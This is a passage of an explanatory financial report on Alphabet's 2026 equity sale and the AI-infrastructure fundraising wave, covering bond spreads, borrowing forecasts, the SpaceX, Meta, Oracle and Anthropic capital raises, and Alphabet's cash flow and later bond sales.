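The two sides were partly answering different questions. For any given amount of spending, Alphabet's bondholders were better off if shareholders paid for some of it. Woodside and Murphy were concerned that the amount was rising, and events in the next two months supported them. Alphabet raised its spending forecast in July and was selling bonds again by early August. Bondholders might still have been worse off without the share sale, since Alphabet might have borrowed even more.

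Others agreed with Woodside. A late-June article on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange operator, mentions people who saw the recent share sales as a sign that the companies would need more debt as well as more equity.

Bondholders would gain nothing extra if the spending succeeded, but they could lose money if it failed badly enough. They therefore have good reason to dislike a risky expansion that shareholders might welcome, especially if their bonds won't mature for several decades.

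### JPMorgan's borrowing forecasts

JPMorgan's forecasts also fit Woodside's view. In November 2025, the bank's strategists expected the data center boom to need about $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds over five years, according to InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025). In June 2026, the month of Alphabet's share sale, they raised their estimate to $2.1 trillion.

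They also raised their forecast for total AI-related capital spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Because that $400 billion increase was smaller than the increase of about $600 billion in their bond forecast, the share of spending they expected bonds to fund rose from about 29% to 38%.

The investment firm Janus Henderson gives JPMorgan's estimates of where the rest would come from:

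| Source of money | $ trillion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | 2.1 | 38% |
| Companies' own cash flow | about 1.1 | 20% |
| New equity | about 0.4 | 7% |
| Riskier loans and bonds, asset-backed debt and private capital | about 1.9 | 35% |

JPMorgan expected companies to sell about $5 of investment-grade bonds for every $1 of new equity. Alphabet's June sale of about $50 billion would make up an eighth of the new equity in the forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that the bank estimated AI-related borrowing at $4.1 trillion across all types of debt.

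JPMorgan's analysts thought AI investment was durable and increasingly profitable, according to another Fortune article. They expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to exceed $900 billion by 2027. But they also expected capex of more than $1.1 trillion that year, which would leave a gap of roughly $200 billion even if business went well.

Forecasts of how much the hyperscalers themselves would borrow varied. BNP Paribas forecast $250 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026, according to Euronext's article. Ma gives $175 billion for the same year, rising to $300 billion a year afterwards. Neither forecast includes SpaceX, which JPMorgan expected to raise $375 billion from debt between 2026 and 2030.

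### What caused the move in June?

News about Alphabet's spending, heavy bond issuance by other companies and changes in the wider market could all have pushed up spreads on technology bonds in June.

Alphabet's own bonds weakened after it announced the share sale, about three weeks before SpaceX sold its bonds, which points to the share sale as the cause. But Alphabet could hardly have moved the average spread for the whole technology sector by itself. If its bonds made up a tenth of the sector, for example, their spread would have had to rise by 50 basis points to lift the average by five. Such a rise is very unlikely, given that Alphabet's default swaps were at only 57 basis points in mid-July.

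The announcement could still have affected other companies' bonds if investors concluded that everyone building AI data centers would spend more. Data center suppliers' shares rose sharply on June 2, which suggests that stock investors drew this conclusion. There is no comparable evidence from the bond market that day.

The supply of new bonds probably mattered more. US investment-grade companies had sold $175 billion of bonds in June by the 26th, a record for the month and 60% more than a year earlier, according to *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* (Farran, 2026). Nvidia and SpaceX sold $25 billion each, which together accounts for about three quarters of the increase over June 2025. If investors sell older technology bonds to buy new ones, spreads on the older bonds rise even if the companies are as safe as before.

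AI was only one reason for the record. *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*, a newsletter by debtserious, cites Bloomberg and also mentions concern that interest rates might rise, which would give any company a reason to borrow early.

Bond investors were already demanding higher yields before Alphabet announced its share sale. In the spring, Meta paid wider spreads on nearly all parts of a six-part bond sale than on its previous sale in October, Treasury & Risk (2026) reported. A fund manager at Muzinich, a corporate debt investment firm, attributed the extra yield on such bonds to doubts about how the market would absorb them and didn't think it necessarily reflected the companies' finances.

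Movements in the wider market are the hardest cause to assess. The war with Iran and worries about inflation pushed government bond yields up at times during the summer. Higher yields lower the price of existing corporate bonds but don't by themselves change their spread, which is measured against government bonds. A general loss of confidence would raise spreads for all companies. By July 17, however, technology bonds had an average spread of 83 basis points, compared with 76 for all investment-grade bonds, according to MUFG. Technology companies used to pay less than the average. *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* (Jackson and Liu, 2026), from J.P. Morgan Asset Management, described the change as a reversal of the sector's "long-held premium status".

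MUFG also found that technology bonds in euros and sterling moved more closely with the rest of their markets than those in dollars did. If investors had mainly feared that technology companies would default, bonds in every currency should have suffered, because the same companies must repay them. An excess of new dollar bonds would better explain the difference, but this is only weak evidence because the sterling index contains few technology bonds.

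The effects of bond supply and spending on bond prices can't be separated completely, because investors consider the bonds they expect a company to sell as well as those already for sale. As far as is known, Alphabet sold no dollar bonds in June, but a sign that it would spend more could still have lowered the price of its existing ones by leading investors to expect more borrowing.

### The July sell-off

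Amazon surprised investors in early July with a $25 billion bond sale. Orders came to 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March, and Amazon had to pay 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds. "Investors are pushing back," Bank of America wrote in a note that Ma quotes.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found a steeper drop across the hyperscalers. Orders fell from nearly five times the bonds on offer in February to less than twice in July, while the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about 0.5. Slok's July figure is below Amazon's 2.5, so either other sales had lower ratios or the two counts differ. Order totals are only a rough guide to demand, as with Alphabet's earlier sales.

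On July 9 S&P unexpectedly cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. About a week later, Moonshot's release of its Kimi K3 model unsettled investors further. SpaceX's bonds did especially badly, and by July 17 the spread on its ten-year bonds had risen by 52 basis points in less than four weeks.

| Percentage points | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average US technology bond | 0.74 (end of May) | 0.83 (July 17) |
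| SpaceX ten-year bond | 1.40 (June 23) | 1.92 (July 17) |
| SpaceX five-year default swap | 1.10 (June) | 1.58 (July 17) |
| Oracle five-year default swap | under 0.50 (mid-2025) | 1.89 (July 17) |

Even with the July losses, the average technology spread had risen by only nine basis points since the end of May, assuming Bloomberg and MUFG used the same index. That increase would lower the price of the $1,000 bond in the earlier example by about $7. The large moves were at Oracle and SpaceX, which had weaker credit ratings than Alphabet and were spending more cash than they earned.

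Oracle's swaps kept rising and reached a record 212 basis points later in the month, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds then cost $212,000 a year, nearly four times the price for Alphabet's bonds on July 17. Apple's swaps were the cheapest among the big technology companies. Apple isn't spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, so the low price of its swaps suggests that investors were worried about AI spending rather than technology companies in general.

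Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that bond investors became less eager to buy AI debt in July. Alphabet's second-quarter results, which included a higher spending forecast and negative free cash flow, added to the pressure on that debt and helped set off a fall in technology stocks on July 23. But Alphabet's forecast can't have started the bond sell-off, because Amazon's sale, Oracle's downgrade and most of the losses on SpaceX's bonds came before it.

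Bonds reacted much less than shares. The index company MSCI, in *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026), attributed this to the hyperscalers' strong balance sheets, which left the risk of default "extremely remote". MSCI also found that, since July 21, bond spreads at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had tended to rise when their share prices fell. This is normal for companies with poor credit ratings, because a falling share price can mean that lenders are at risk too, but it is unusual for a company like Alphabet, whose lenders would be repaid even if its shares lost most of their value. MSCI suggested that investors had begun to treat AI companies' shares and bonds as parts of the same bet.

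### Alphabet's 100-year bond

The price of Alphabet's sterling bond due in 2126 fell by about a tenth in under six months, without much change in the bond's credit risk. Alphabet sold it in February for slightly less than its face value. On July 23 it traded below 90 pence per pound of face value for the first time, at 89.978 pence, according to TMTPost's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔*.

At that price, the bond's 6.125% interest gives a buyer a yield of about 6.8%, roughly 0.7 percentage points higher than in February. The bond's price falls by almost 15 pence for each percentage point its yield rises, which accounts for the loss of about 10 pence.

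Only a small part of this came from a rise in Alphabet's credit spread. Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) reported that the bond was due to be sold at a yield 1.2 percentage points above UK government bonds. The spread later peaked at about 1.4 points. If both figures use the same benchmark, the rise of 0.2 points cost investors about 3 pence. The other 7 pence or so came from higher yields on UK government bonds, as investors worried about inflation and government deficits.

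Small changes like these affect the prices of very long bonds more than those of shorter ones. Even a rise of five basis points, the average for technology bonds in June, would reduce the value of £1,000 of the century bond by about £7.50, roughly twice the loss on a ten-year bond.

Alphabet's dollar bonds followed a similar path. Its 40-year bond had a spread of about 0.95 points in February, according to Particle.news' *Alphabet Raises About $32 Billion in Global Bonds, Including Rare 100-Year Note*. In August, the spread for the same maturity was about 1.3 points, according to Dina's (2026) *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*. That change is much bigger than the one in June, but it covers six months, and these two bond sales don't show how much of it came after the share sale.

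### Strong companies with much more debt

Moody's analysts wrote in July that credit measures were "still very strong for most of these companies", but that their balance sheets were changing materially because they had borrowed so much. The five hyperscalers had raised nearly $302 billion from shares and bonds in 2026 by July 22, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Alphabet had raised about a third of that, with about $50 billion from its June sale and about $52 billion from bonds.

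Goldman Sachs used a wider definition that covers AI-related bonds and loans worldwide but excludes shares. It counted $489 billion by late July, compared with its estimate of $322 billion for all of 2025, Axios reported.

Montgomery Investment Management, an Australian fund manager, calculates that the hyperscalers' debt rose in six months from 0.9 to 1.8 times their yearly profit before interest, tax and depreciation. Alphabet was one of the safest borrowers in the group, so this average was a poor reason to sell its bonds. Its $100 billion of debt at the start of June was about 0.7 times its 2025 profit on the same measure, and it had more than enough cash to repay all of it.

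### Limits on how much a fund can hold

An investor who is certain that Alphabet will repay its debt can still refuse to buy more of it, because many investors limit how much they hold in any one company. US law allows a fund to call itself diversified only if, for three quarters of its assets, it puts no more than 5% into any one company. Ordinary European investment funds face a similar 5% limit, which national regulators can raise to 10% for some holdings. Many funds and insurers set themselves lower limits, and some also limit how much they invest in any one industry.

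A $10 billion bond fund with a 2% limit on any one company can hold at most $200 million of Alphabet's bonds. If it already has $180 million and Alphabet issues a new bond with an attractive yield, the fund can buy only $20 million unless it sells some of its old ones. When many funds sell old bonds at once to make room, the prices of those bonds fall and their spreads rise. MUFG listed both concentration limits and this kind of selling among ten reasons for the wider spreads on technology bonds.

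The legal limits probably didn't restrict funds' purchases of Alphabet's bonds. Even if all $100 billion of Alphabet's debt had been in dollars, rather than in several currencies, it would have made up little more than 1% of the roughly $8 trillion US investment-grade market. A fund that bought the bonds in proportion to the market would have been far below 5%. The lower limits that funds set for themselves, especially for whole industries, are more likely to have restricted them. AI-related debt grew from 1% of new investment-grade bonds in 2024 to 18% in the first half of 2026, according to Montgomery Investment Management. By June 19, the hyperscalers had joined the banks among the 15 largest borrowers in Neuberger Berman's ranking of the US market.

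Selling shares helps with this problem because ordinary shares don't count toward bond funds' limits on a company's debt. The money Alphabet raised from shareholders in June didn't have to come from bond funds close to those limits. But the benefit lasts only if Alphabet borrows less as a result, and Woodside doubted it would.

Index funds have less choice. They generally buy whatever enters the index, so they lend more to the hyperscalers as those companies borrow more. Baynes (2026), a strategist at Vanguard, warned in August that people who own both stock and bond funds may be betting on AI twice without realizing it. He stressed that the companies could easily pay their debts, but he worried that spreads were still close to historical lows, so investors were getting very little extra yield for holding so much debt from so few borrowers.

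## How did the sale fit into the fundraising wave of June 2026?

Alphabet was one of four large technology companies that raised unusually large sums in June 2026. Together with Amazon, SpaceX and Nvidia, it sold about $196 billion of securities in the deals below, including about $136 billion of equity. These totals exclude Alphabet's $40 billion ATM programme, because Alphabet sold nothing under it that month.

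| Priced | Company and type of sale | Size | Investors' orders | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Alphabet, shares and preferred stock | $50 billion | More than offered, no total published | General corporate purposes, including AI infrastructure |
| Early June | Amazon, Canadian dollar bonds | about $10 billion | – | – |
| June 11 | SpaceX, initial public offering | $75 billion, later about $86 billion | – | AI and rocket launches |
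| Mid-June | Nvidia, bonds | $25 billion | about $85 billion | Cash reserves and a benchmark for its borrowing costs |
| June 23 | SpaceX, bonds | $25 billion | about $89 billion | Repaying a short-term loan |

The companies raised the money for different reasons. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in AI data centers, hardly needed it. Analysts expected its free cash flow to exceed $200 billion in its current financial year, according to Mahoning Matters' *SpaceX preparing AI bond offering* (2026). Nvidia was selling bonds for the first time in five years, and Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (2026) reported that it wanted more cash on hand and a benchmark, a set of traded bonds whose prices show the interest rate lenders currently charge it. Nvidia had planned to borrow $20 billion but took $25 billion after investors' orders reached $85 billion.

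Amazon's sale was the largest ever by a company in Canadian dollars. It broke the record that Alphabet had set about a month earlier.

### SpaceX's initial public offering

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, became an AI company in February 2026 when it bought xAI, Musk's AI developer. It filed for its IPO on May 20, twelve days before Alphabet announced its sale. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Seeks $75 Billion in Record IPO to Fund AI, Launch* (2026) reported on June 3 that SpaceX would offer shares at a fixed price of $135. Companies going public usually give investors a price range and set the final price after seeing the orders.

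SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at that price on June 11. The sale valued the company at $1.77 trillion, as Reuters (2026) reported, so new investors paid $75 billion for about 4% of it. SpaceX also gave its underwriters an option on another 83.3 million shares, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). The full option would have brought the total to $86.2 billion. Published figures for the final total are $85.7 billion and $86 billion.

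SpaceX had a net loss of $4.28 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, after losing nearly $5 billion in 2025. Its AI division alone lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, Mahoning Matters reported. The rocket and Starlink satellite internet businesses were doing much better financially.

Investors in SpaceX's IPO were paying for growth the company had not yet achieved. At the IPO price, SpaceX was worth about 49 times its forecast revenue for 2026. Analysts expected revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $177 billion in 2030, and they did not expect positive free cash flow until 2030.

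The shares peaked at about $203 but had fallen to $124 by July 21, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. They later recovered, and in mid-November the company was worth about $1.9 trillion, somewhat more than at the IPO.

### SpaceX's bonds

SpaceX priced its first public bond sale on June 23, twelve days after the IPO. It had sought $20 billion and sold $25 billion of bonds, which mature in five to 30 years. SpaceX (2026) said it would use the money mainly to repay a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that funds a company until it can arrange longer-term financing. The loan was due in September 2027.

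Much of the debt came from xAI and the social network X. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026) reported that the sale cut annual interest from $1.8 billion to $1.5 billion, even though SpaceX would owe more than before. The rates on the five bonds imply about $1.46 billion in interest a year, consistent with the reported $1.5 billion.

Credit rating agencies placed SpaceX two or three steps above junk, the riskier part of the bond market. GlobalCapital and Mahoning Matters disagree about whether S&P or Fitch gave it the higher rating.

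Investors charged SpaceX more than other companies with similar ratings. Quartz (2026) reported that SpaceX's ten-year bond paid 1.4 percentage points more than US government bonds, and about half a point more than a comparable bond from the chipmaker Intel. The average US bond rated BBB paid about 0.95 points more than government bonds in February, according to TwentyFour Asset Management. If that average had changed little by June, SpaceX paid about 0.45 points more than the average. Oracle was a closer match because it was also borrowing heavily for AI, and its ten-year bond paid 1.45 points more than government bonds in February.

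The extra yield was too small to hold up the price. By Friday of that week, investors had lost about $360 million relative to government bonds, according to 高. A large dealer quoted the 30-year bonds at a spread up to 0.28 percentage points wider than the 1.75 points at issue. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax, told Bloomberg he had expected some widening "but not this much", as quoted in VermögensZentrum's *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation*. He blamed the fall in SpaceX's shares, the larger size of the sale and investors' uncertainty about how to price the company's risk.

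The losses grew over the following month, especially on the longest bonds:

| SpaceX bond | Amount | Price on June 23 | Price on July 21 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.35%, due 2031 | $7.0 billion | 99.92 | 97.71 | −2.2% |
| 5.65%, due 2033 | $6.0 billion | 99.84 | 96.60 | −3.2% |
| 5.875%, due 2036 | $6.0 billion | 99.83 | 94.66 | −5.2% |
| 6.6%, due 2046 | $2.5 billion | 99.93 | 91.19 | −8.7% |
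| 6.65%, due 2056 | $3.5 billion | 99.45 | 89.73 | −9.8% |

At these prices, the $25 billion of bonds had lost about $1.2 billion. Rising government bond yields caused part of this loss, but not most of the fall in the longest bonds. GlobalCapital compared those with Amazon's 30- and 40-year bonds, sold in early July, which had lost only about two percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon's bonds had traded for two weeks less. But Nvidia's 20-year bonds also held up much better in June. Their spread widened by only 0.08 points while SpaceX's bonds were falling.

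### Raising money with profits and without them

SpaceX had fewer ways to fund its spending than Alphabet. A company that spends more than it earns can't pay for data centers from its own cash flow, and lenders charge it more because they are less sure of being repaid. The pecking order theory predicts that such a company will sell shares. Alphabet still had plenty of room to borrow, so its decision to sell shares is harder to explain.

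| | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Profit or loss, first quarter of 2026 | $62.6 billion | −$4.3 billion |
| Free cash flow in 2025 | $73 billion | about −$14 billion |
| Moody's credit rating | Aa2 | Baa1 |
| Equity sold in June | $50 billion | about $86 billion |
| As a share of the company's value | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The IPO left SpaceX with about $101 billion in cash. S&P expected the company to use up about $113 billion by the end of 2027 and another $90 billion in 2028. On that forecast, SpaceX would need more money within about 18 months of the largest IPO ever. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, thought it made sense for SpaceX to start borrowing from bond investors soon after the IPO, because it would need them again.

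A buyer of SpaceX's shares was therefore relying on future investors to keep funding the company. Alphabet's shareholders faced much less of this risk. If investors had stopped buying its securities, Alphabet could have slowed new projects and paid for much of its existing plan with cash from Search, YouTube and Cloud, although its purchase commitments would have limited how quickly it could cut spending.

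### Google's stake in SpaceX and its computing contract

Google had reason to want SpaceX's IPO to succeed. In January 2015, it and the fund company Fidelity invested $1 billion in SpaceX for a combined stake of just under 10%. SpaceX has issued many shares since then, so the same holding would now be a smaller percentage. Each 1% of the company was worth $17.7 billion at the IPO price, so even a 3% stake would have been worth more than Alphabet raised in June.

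For Alphabet, selling its SpaceX stake would have been a poor substitute for selling its own shares. Large shareholders usually have to wait months after an IPO to sell, and selling tens of billions of dollars of stock at once would probably have pushed down the price. The stake weakens the theory that Alphabet raised money in early June to get ahead of SpaceX, because Alphabet would lose from a weak SpaceX IPO, but it could still have preferred to go first. Alphabet's three lead banks also worked on SpaceX's bond sale, so they were well placed to know what else was coming to the market that month.

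Google is also one of SpaceX's largest computing customers. It has agreed to pay about $30 billion for computing power through mid-2029, Mahoning Matters reported, citing Bloomberg. That is roughly $10 billion a year, while SpaceX's total revenue was running at about $19 billion a year in the first quarter. Google has its own cloud business, but Sundar Pichai had told analysts in April that the company was short of capacity, and renting is faster than building.

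Anthropic had a similar contract with SpaceX worth about $45 billion. Shortly before SpaceX began presenting its IPO to investors, Musk wrote on X that either side could cancel that contract with 90 days' notice. The prospectus had not made this clear. Contracts like these are much weaker evidence of future revenue if the customer can cancel with three months' notice.

Several of the companies raising money therefore depended on one another. Alphabet was an investor in Anthropic, which was buying computing power from both Google and SpaceX, and Google was also paying SpaceX. If demand for AI fell sharply, an investor with shares in Alphabet, Anthropic and SpaceX would probably lose money on all three at once.

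### Did the new shares take money from other stocks?

An investor who wants $1 million of SpaceX shares and has no spare cash must sell something else. If many investors do this in the same month, shares in other companies may fall even though nothing has changed at those companies. This is often called crowding out.

The amounts were large compared with the usual supply of new shares. American companies normally return more money to stock investors than they raise from them. S&P 500 companies spent about $940 billion on buybacks in 2024, or about $78 billion a month. Alphabet and SpaceX together raised $136 billion in June 2026, equal to nearly two months of buybacks at the 2024 rate. Alphabet had also stopped its own buybacks.

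But $136 billion was small compared with the value of existing shares. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone were worth about $8.5 trillion in July, so investors could have paid for all the new stock by selling 1.6% of their holdings in those three companies. The buyers' money also stays in the financial system. SpaceX and Alphabet put it in the bank or in safe securities until they spend it, and then it goes to suppliers and their employees.

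The timing of price changes only weakly supports the crowding-out explanation. Technology shares did badly in late June, after investors had paid for both deals. But SpaceX's shares initially rose about 50% above their offering price, which would be surprising if buyers had run out of money. Worries about AI spending were also growing, and the sharpest falls came in July, after the release of a cheap Chinese AI model.

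Weekly data on money entering and leaving funds would give a better idea of investors' appetite for stocks, but it would miss trades within a fund, such as a manager selling Microsoft to buy SpaceX.

The new shares probably held down the prices of other large technology stocks slightly, but there is no good evidence that they caused the summer's big declines.

### Did the bonds crowd out other borrowers?

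The evidence for bonds is better because the press reports how many orders investors place. The table shows orders per dollar of bonds in some of the largest dollar-denominated sales.

| Sale | Size | Orders | Orders per dollar sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | $30 billion | $125 billion | 4.2 |
| Oracle, February 2026 | $25 billion | $129 billion | 5.2 |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | $20 billion | $103 billion | 5.2 |
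| Meta, April 2026 | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8 |
| Nvidia, June 2026 | $25 billion | $85 billion | 3.4 |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $25 billion | $89 billion | 3.6 |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $25 billion | about $63 billion | 2.5 |

Demand had begun to weaken before June. Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) described signs of fatigue at the end of April, a month before Alphabet announced its share sale. The June deals may still have contributed to Amazon's weaker result in July. The companies differ in risk and in the yields they offered, so small differences between these ratios don't mean much.

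Other companies could still borrow despite the AI deals. Even without Nvidia and SpaceX, investment-grade US companies sold $125 billion of bonds in the first 26 days of June, more than the roughly $109 billion that all such companies sold in the same period of 2025.

Some borrowers may have had to offer higher yields, though. Jeff Schrom, a credit strategist at the investment bank Baird, expected that the hyperscalers could sell very large amounts of debt as long as they paid ever wider spreads, according to 高. This is a milder form of crowding out, in which everyone can borrow but pays more for it. Technology spreads rose only slightly in June, so the extra cost was small then.

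SpaceX's June bond sale also took less new money from the economy than the $25 billion it raised, because $20 billion went to repay the banks that had made the bridge loan. The banks could then lend that money to others.

### Which deals set records?

Capital Brief called Alphabet's $85 billion deal the biggest equity transaction of all time, but that figure includes the unsold ATM shares.

| Deal | Sold at once | Including later sales on the stock exchange |
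|---|---|---|
| Petrobras, 2010 | about $70 billion | about $70 billion |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | $50 billion | up to $90 billion |
| SpaceX IPO, June 2026 | about $86 billion | about $86 billion |
| Meta, October 2026 | $37.5 billion | up to about $98 billion |
| Anthropic IPO, November 2026 | $81 billion | $81 billion |

Without those shares, Alphabet's sale looks smaller than Petrobras's $70 billion sale, but Alphabet raised much more cash. Brazil's government got about $42.5 billion of the Petrobras shares in exchange for giving the company the right to produce oil from offshore fields, so other investors paid less than $30 billion.

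Alphabet's $50 billion sale was arguably the largest cash sale of new shares by a company already on the stock market, though it was much smaller than the two largest IPOs. If at-the-market (ATM) programmes are also counted, Alphabet held the record for less than five months before Meta took it.

SpaceX's claim to the largest IPO was clearer at first, since the previous record, set by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019, was $29.4 billion. In November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81.3 billion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, called Anthropic's IPO the largest on record, comparing it with the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised.

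However, SpaceX raised $85.7 billion including the extra shares its underwriters bought, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic would have to sell another $4.4 billion of shares to pass that. This is about 5% of its offering, and underwriters often have an option to buy an extra 15%, usually for 30 days. So Anthropic has the record for the initial sale, but the record for the final total may not be settled until mid-December.

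Anthropic also received slightly less than the headline amount. It sold about 956 million of the shares, worth $79.3 billion, and existing shareholders sold the rest.

Less than six months after selling its own shares, Alphabet planned to put more money into Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to sell another $26 billion of stock privately, with Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies taking part.

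### Meta sells shares too

Meta considered a share sale within days of Alphabet's. Its executives studied the structures Alphabet had used, including mandatory convertible preferred stock, but had not hired any banks and could still decide against a sale, according to Asianet Newsable. Meta's shares fell nearly 7% that afternoon on the report, compared with a 3.9% fall in Alphabet's shares after it announced its sale.

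Meta waited until October 26 to announce plans to sell $35 billion of ordinary shares and preferred stock, followed by up to $60 billion of shares through an ATM programme. Strong demand let it increase the sale of ordinary shares from $22.5 billion to $25 billion, which brought the possible total to $97.5 billion. Citing Bloomberg, 杨 reported in *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购* that investors ordered about five times the number of ordinary shares on offer. The 15 largest buyers received about 70% of the ordinary shares.

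Meta priced the shares at $625 each, 2.7% below its closing price on the last trading day before the announcement. Alphabet's discount, measured the same way, was about 5.6%, so Meta got slightly better terms even though its sale was larger relative to the company. Investors may have been less surprised, since they had known for months that Meta was considering a sale. The buyers had a small loss almost immediately, because the stock closed at $620 on October 27.

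The structure of Meta's raise closely resembles Alphabet's. Both companies combined an immediate sale of ordinary shares with mandatory convertible preferred stock and a large at-the-market (ATM) programme. Meta announced that its preferred stock is divided into depositary shares in the same way. The main difference is when Meta gets the money.

Meta sold the $25 billion of ordinary shares through a forward sale, which Alphabet's ATM agreement also allows. Meta received no cash at first. It has until November 19, 2027 to issue new shares to Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, and it expects about $24.9 billion in return, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).

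This protects Meta if its share price falls, but if the price doubles, Meta still has to sell the new shares at about the old price. The dilution comes later, when Meta issues those shares. Alphabet received its $49.5 billion within days and could earn interest on it, but its share count rose immediately.

Meta also had a buyer from the AI industry, Nvidia, which planned to invest $3 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. Nvidia sells Meta chips for its data centers, so some of that money could return to Nvidia as revenue. Berkshire's $10 billion purchase of Alphabet shares was a better sign of confidence, because Berkshire doesn't sell AI chips and would profit only if the shares did well.

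Meta is also copying an older feature of Alphabet's, non-voting Class C shares. In January 2027 it will create them and give shareholders one for each share they own. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) lists raising capital among their uses. Entities linked to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled 56.1% of the votes in October. Meta can sell Class C shares to raise more equity without reducing that percentage. Alphabet did this in its own raise, where half of the ordinary shares it sold were Class C.

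### Oracle sold shares first

Oracle, another hyperscaler, sold shares to fund AI before Alphabet did. In early February 2026, it announced that it would raise $45–50 billion during the year, about half of it from equity.

| | Oracle | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February | June | October |
| Ordinary shares sold at once | – | $30.7 billion | $25 billion |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $5 billion | $19.25 billion | $12.5 billion |
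| Ordinary shares to be sold over time | up to $20 billion | up to $40 billion | up to $60 billion |

Oracle needed the equity more than Alphabet did. In its financial year to May, Oracle's operations generated $32 billion in cash, but its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. GlobalCapital put its debt at about four times its cash.

Meta's similar plan doesn't prove that it was following Alphabet, because Oracle had used preferred stock and gradual share sales four months before Alphabet did. Reports from June do show that Meta's executives looked closely at Alphabet's deal. Alphabet was a more useful precedent for them than Oracle because Meta, like Alphabet, had high credit ratings and more cash than debt. Oracle had shown only that investors would buy new shares from a hyperscaler under financial pressure.

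## Did the equity sale replace borrowing?

Alphabet kept selling bonds after June, about as often as before. From August to November it borrowed roughly $40 billion in four currencies, plus further sums in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. It had borrowed about $52 billion from February to May. Anthony Woodside of L&G was right that Alphabet would sell shares in addition to borrowing. But Alphabet spent more than it had planned, and by the end of September it had raised about $62 billion from shareholders. Without that money it would have had to borrow more, hold less cash or build less.

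In its June presentation, Alphabet listed "debt issuances" alongside operating cash flow and the equity offering as ways to pay for its investments, but didn't say how much would come from each source. The later bond sales fit that plan.

### Results in July and October

In July, Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Analysts had expected $187.8 billion on average, according to Kataria. Alphabet also reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public, and the deficit grew in the third quarter.

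| 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 45.8 | 39.1 | 42.3 | 127.1 |
| Capex | 35.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 132.0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **10.1** | **−5.9** | **−9.1** | **−4.8** |
| Profit | 62.6 | 112.2 | 26.5 | 201.2 |

Alphabet's $112.2 billion profit in the second quarter did little to pay for data centers. Its operations earned $40.8 billion before tax, and another $98.0 billion came from other income, mainly increases in the value of its stakes in other companies. The cash deficit understates how much Alphabet was building because its unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by about $5 billion from March, to $29.1 billion at the end of June. If it had paid those extra bills before the quarter ended, the deficit would have been nearly $11 billion.

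The third-quarter deficit surprised analysts, who had expected about $2.7 billion, according to 高. Operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier even though operating profit rose 30%. Capital spending was below the $55.1 billion analysts had forecast, so it didn't cause the surprise.

Much of the difference was due to timing. Rijo calculates that changes in items such as inventory, customers' unpaid bills and taxes absorbed $17.4 billion of cash, whereas a year earlier they had added $3.8 billion. Without these changes, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Some of the money should come back when customers pay. But Alphabet now sells its AI chips as complete systems, so it has to pay for inventory before it can deliver it. Its inventory grew by another $3.3 billion in the third quarter, to $13.3 billion, and part of this cash may stay tied up for as long as the chip business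 grows.

Demand for computing remained strong. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported record capex in the same quarter that Cloud revenue doubled. Even so, capex rose to 40% of Alphabet's total revenue, from 23% a year earlier.

On October 28, Anat Ashkenazi kept the 2026 capex forecast at $195–205 billion. She said Alphabet would give more detail about 2027 with its fourth-quarter results, EconoTimes reported. 高 mentions capex of more than $300 billion in 2027, but that is probably an outside forecast, since Ashkenazi had not given a figure.

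### Bond sales from August to November

Alphabet returned to the bond market in early August, about two weeks after its July results. It sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in ten parts, with maturities from two to 40 years, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026).

| Sale | Amount | In US dollars | Orders from investors | Yield or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
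| August, US dollars | $25 billion | $25 billion | about $115 billion at the peak | 40-year bond: 1.3 points over US government bonds |
| August, Australian dollars | A$5.5 billion | about $4 billion | more than A$18 billion at the peak | – |
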